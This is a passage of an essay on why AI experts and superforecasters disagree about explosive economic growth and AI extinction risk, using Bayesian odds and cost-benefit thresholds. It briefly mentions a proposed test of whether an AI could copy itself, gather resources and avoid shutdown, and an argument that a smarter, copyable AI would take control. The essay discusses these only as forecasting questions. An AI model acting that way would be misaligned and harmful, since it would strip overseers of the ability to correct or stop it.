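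Economic models are his first example of a weak argument. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model produces runaway growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others, so readers can keep whichever assumptions they already found plausible.

Besiroglu's own best numbers have the same weakness. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports his point that a chip costing about $50,000 performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If its software were as efficient as the brain, the chip could earn back its price within a year, and the economy's productive capacity could double annually. The calculation gives no reason to expect such software, so it will alarm only people who already expect it.

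Economists have their own comparisons. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (December 2026) compared Anthropic's "extreme" scenario of 15.4% growth with the spread of broadband, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. The comparison makes 15.4% look absurd to a reader who remembers how revolutionary the internet seemed, but it assumes that AI is the same kind of thing as broadband, which is the point in dispute.

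Bayes' rule shows how little a weak argument can do. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A 2.5% chance of explosive growth is odds of 1 to 39. Evidence three times likelier under explosive growth turns this into 3 to 39, or about 7%. The same evidence turns the experts' 25%, which is 1 to 3, into 3 to 3, or 50%. Both groups have reasoned correctly from the same facts, but the gap between them has grown from 22.5 percentage points to about 43.

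| Strength of the evidence | Starting from 2.5% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times likelier if explosive growth is coming | 7% | 50% |
| 40 times likelier if it is coming | 51% | 93% |
| 350 times likelier if it is coming | 90% | 99% |
| 6 times likelier if it is not coming | 0.4% | 5% |

The experts' odds start 13 times as high as the superforecasters' and keep that ratio on every row. Shared evidence can't change the ratio and can only make the difference unimportant by bringing both groups close enough to certainty.

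Clancy admits that his explanation is partly circular, since he can call any argument weak if it fails to persuade people. It also assumes that both sides agree on how strong each piece of evidence is, and the collaboration suggests that they don't. If one person thinks a six-step argument triples the odds and another thinks it does nothing, they will reach different estimates even if they start from the same prior. Coey attributes more of the disagreement to how the two camps treat bottlenecks. He may be partly right about growth, but the people in the collaboration knew what their opponents thought about extinction and still disagreed.

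Another puzzle is why neither side treated the other's opinion as evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical priors, and who all know one another's final estimates, can't keep disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it plainly fails here. Still, a person with a different prior can learn from a well-informed opponent. Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction from 33% to 20–25% because of the tournament. He would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account of the superforecasters' objections had impressed him more.

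One of the collaboration's readers thought the worried side should have changed its view much more than it did. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade forecasters with proven records is probably too weak to be an exception. Another reader had suggested that the worried side needs long arguments only because it predicts a departure from history, while sceptics can point to the record. That explains why the arguments are long, but it does not make them more reliable. The first reader's case is good against very high estimates but weaker on questions about AI progress, which the same forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

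### What would bring them together

An observation can bring the camps to agree only if one of them thought it very unlikely. Most news about AI's abilities doesn't qualify, because Moll and Imas already accept the explosion in capabilities and still don't expect explosive growth. They also decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast doesn't contradict an expert who gives explosive growth a 25% chance by the end of the century.

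The participants in the collaboration and its organisers came up with about 250 ideas for better tests. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration, and years without one would reassure the worried group. Yet on average the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups' other favourite questions hardly overlapped. The worried group wanted to know about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

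This is partly arithmetic, since a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect to be alarmed soon. If they thought there was a 20% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate today would have to be at least 0.2%.

The most persuasive evidence of coming explosive growth would be faster growth itself. Suppose the world economy grew by 8% in a year that wasn't a rebound from a slump. The chance of seeing such a year might be 60% if explosive growth is coming, since it could come first, and perhaps 1% if it isn't. These figures are invented, but they would raise the superforecasters' probability of explosive growth from 2.5% to about 61%, and the experts' from 25% to 95%, because the observation would be 60 times likelier if explosive growth were coming. The evidence against it would be two decades in which machines could do nearly all cognitive work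 while growth stayed below 4%. If that were seven times likelier without an explosion to come, the experts' probability would fall from 25% to under 5%.

Neither observation would come in time to be much use, because the first would come after the transformation had begun and the second would take twenty years.

### Slower is still in the same direction

In the meantime, Williams takes a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He thinks a sceptic should concede that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability, but he doubts that the transformation will come within a few years. His first reason is a prior belief that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a claim about the fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence.

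He adds that none of the arguments he knows for this scepticism is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the people he affectionately calls "crazy" may be right. He also points out that even if the arguments succeed, they show only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and social change more gradual than the advocates expect. A country would still have to prepare for machines that do most work, though it would be much better off with thirty years to do so than with five.

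His position is persuasive about work and power, where the direction of change matters at almost any speed, but less persuasive about extinction. Slower change gives people more chances to notice and correct failures, so doubts about speed may also be doubts about whether extinction happens at all. Advocates who agree with him about direction can't count that as agreement about extinction.

The growth economist Charles Jones takes a similar middle position. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) considers both a large acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years, but expects something in between. He adds that nobody knows what automating intelligence will ultimately do. Jones went on leave from Stanford in June to work for Anthropic, which first approached him after the article was in proof.

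### Does not knowing make AI safe?

Tyler Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also warns that people who argue about the subject for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society survives. He thinks nobody can choose to keep things as they are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. People may as well get the benefits of AI, in his view, and get them before China does.

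Alexander calls this step from ignorance to reassurance the "safe uncertainty fallacy". In Astral Codex Ten he imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders in need of uranium or any number of other things. But listing a hundred possibilities doesn't reduce the chance that they kill us to 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and could have been divided differently. Past cases don't settle the odds either, because the answer depends on which cases weLcount. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor.

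Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason for a low number. But his own rule is to say 50% when you know nothing. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50% each to the claims that it will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich and that it will change very little, and those probabilities can't all be right.

Mowshowitz answered Cowen differently, arguing that a person can predict the broad outcome without knowing the details. If people create something smarter and faster than they are, and anyone can copy it and give it a goal, he expects it to end up in control, and he thinks most of the resulting futures would be bad for us. He would therefore find real agnosticism about such futures frightening. He wouldn't board an aeroplane with a 90% chance of landing safely, and if told that everyone must fly someday, he would work on aeroplane safety. He accepts that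 the world can't stand still, and he shares Cowen's enthusiasm for almost every other technology.

The aeroplane example is a good answer to anyone who treats unknown risk as no risk. The claim that most futures are bad is much less secure, because it assumes disaster is the default, which the superforecasters reject. Cowen is right that a vivid story of destruction shouldn't raise anyone's estimate much, and that delay has downsides. But his agnosticism applies to specific scenarios, and "AI goes very badly" covers so many of them that it can be likely even if each one is unlikely.

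Forecasters can admit ignorance by giving a range instead of a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star, and three others might have one. Your "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, the part you have evidence for, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, the most that your evidence allows. For AI risk, the range might be 1% to 30%. If a policy is worthwhile at 1%, people can support it without agreeing on where in the range the true probability lies.

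### Acting on a 10% chance

The camps disagree less about what to do than about what will happen. One sceptic in the collaboration said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. Cowen himself supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

Suppose a precaution costs the same whatever happens and helps only if rapid change comes in the next decade. For someone who gives that change a 10% chance, the precaution is worth having if its benefit in that case is more than ten times its cost. At 2.5% the benefit would have to be more than forty times the cost, and at 25% more than four times. The two groups in the tournament would therefore disagree only about measures whose benefit falls between four and forty times their cost. Both should support any measure above that range,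 provided it works.

Independent inspection of AI companies is probably in that class. A team of inspectors costs very little compared with what the companies spend, and it can find out whether AI is really speeding up its own development. Planning how to support people if millions of office jobs disappear within two or three years is probably in it too, since a government could use much of the plan in an ordinary recession. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify if the chance of rapid change is 10%. It would deprive everyone of the medicines and income that AI might bring, and nine times out of ten there would have been no rapid change to guard against. But a government can work out now how it would impose a halt, and with whom.

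The same person should keep saving for retirement and finish their degree, because they will probably need both. They have less reason to borrow heavily against a career that depends on one kind of office work.

It also helps to decide in advance what would change the estimate. Evidence that is three times as likely if change is rapid as if it is not should raise a 10% estimate to 25%, and evidence that favors the opposite by the same ratio should lower it to under 4%. People who write down now which results would count for or against rapid change, and by what date, will find it harder to explain those results away later.
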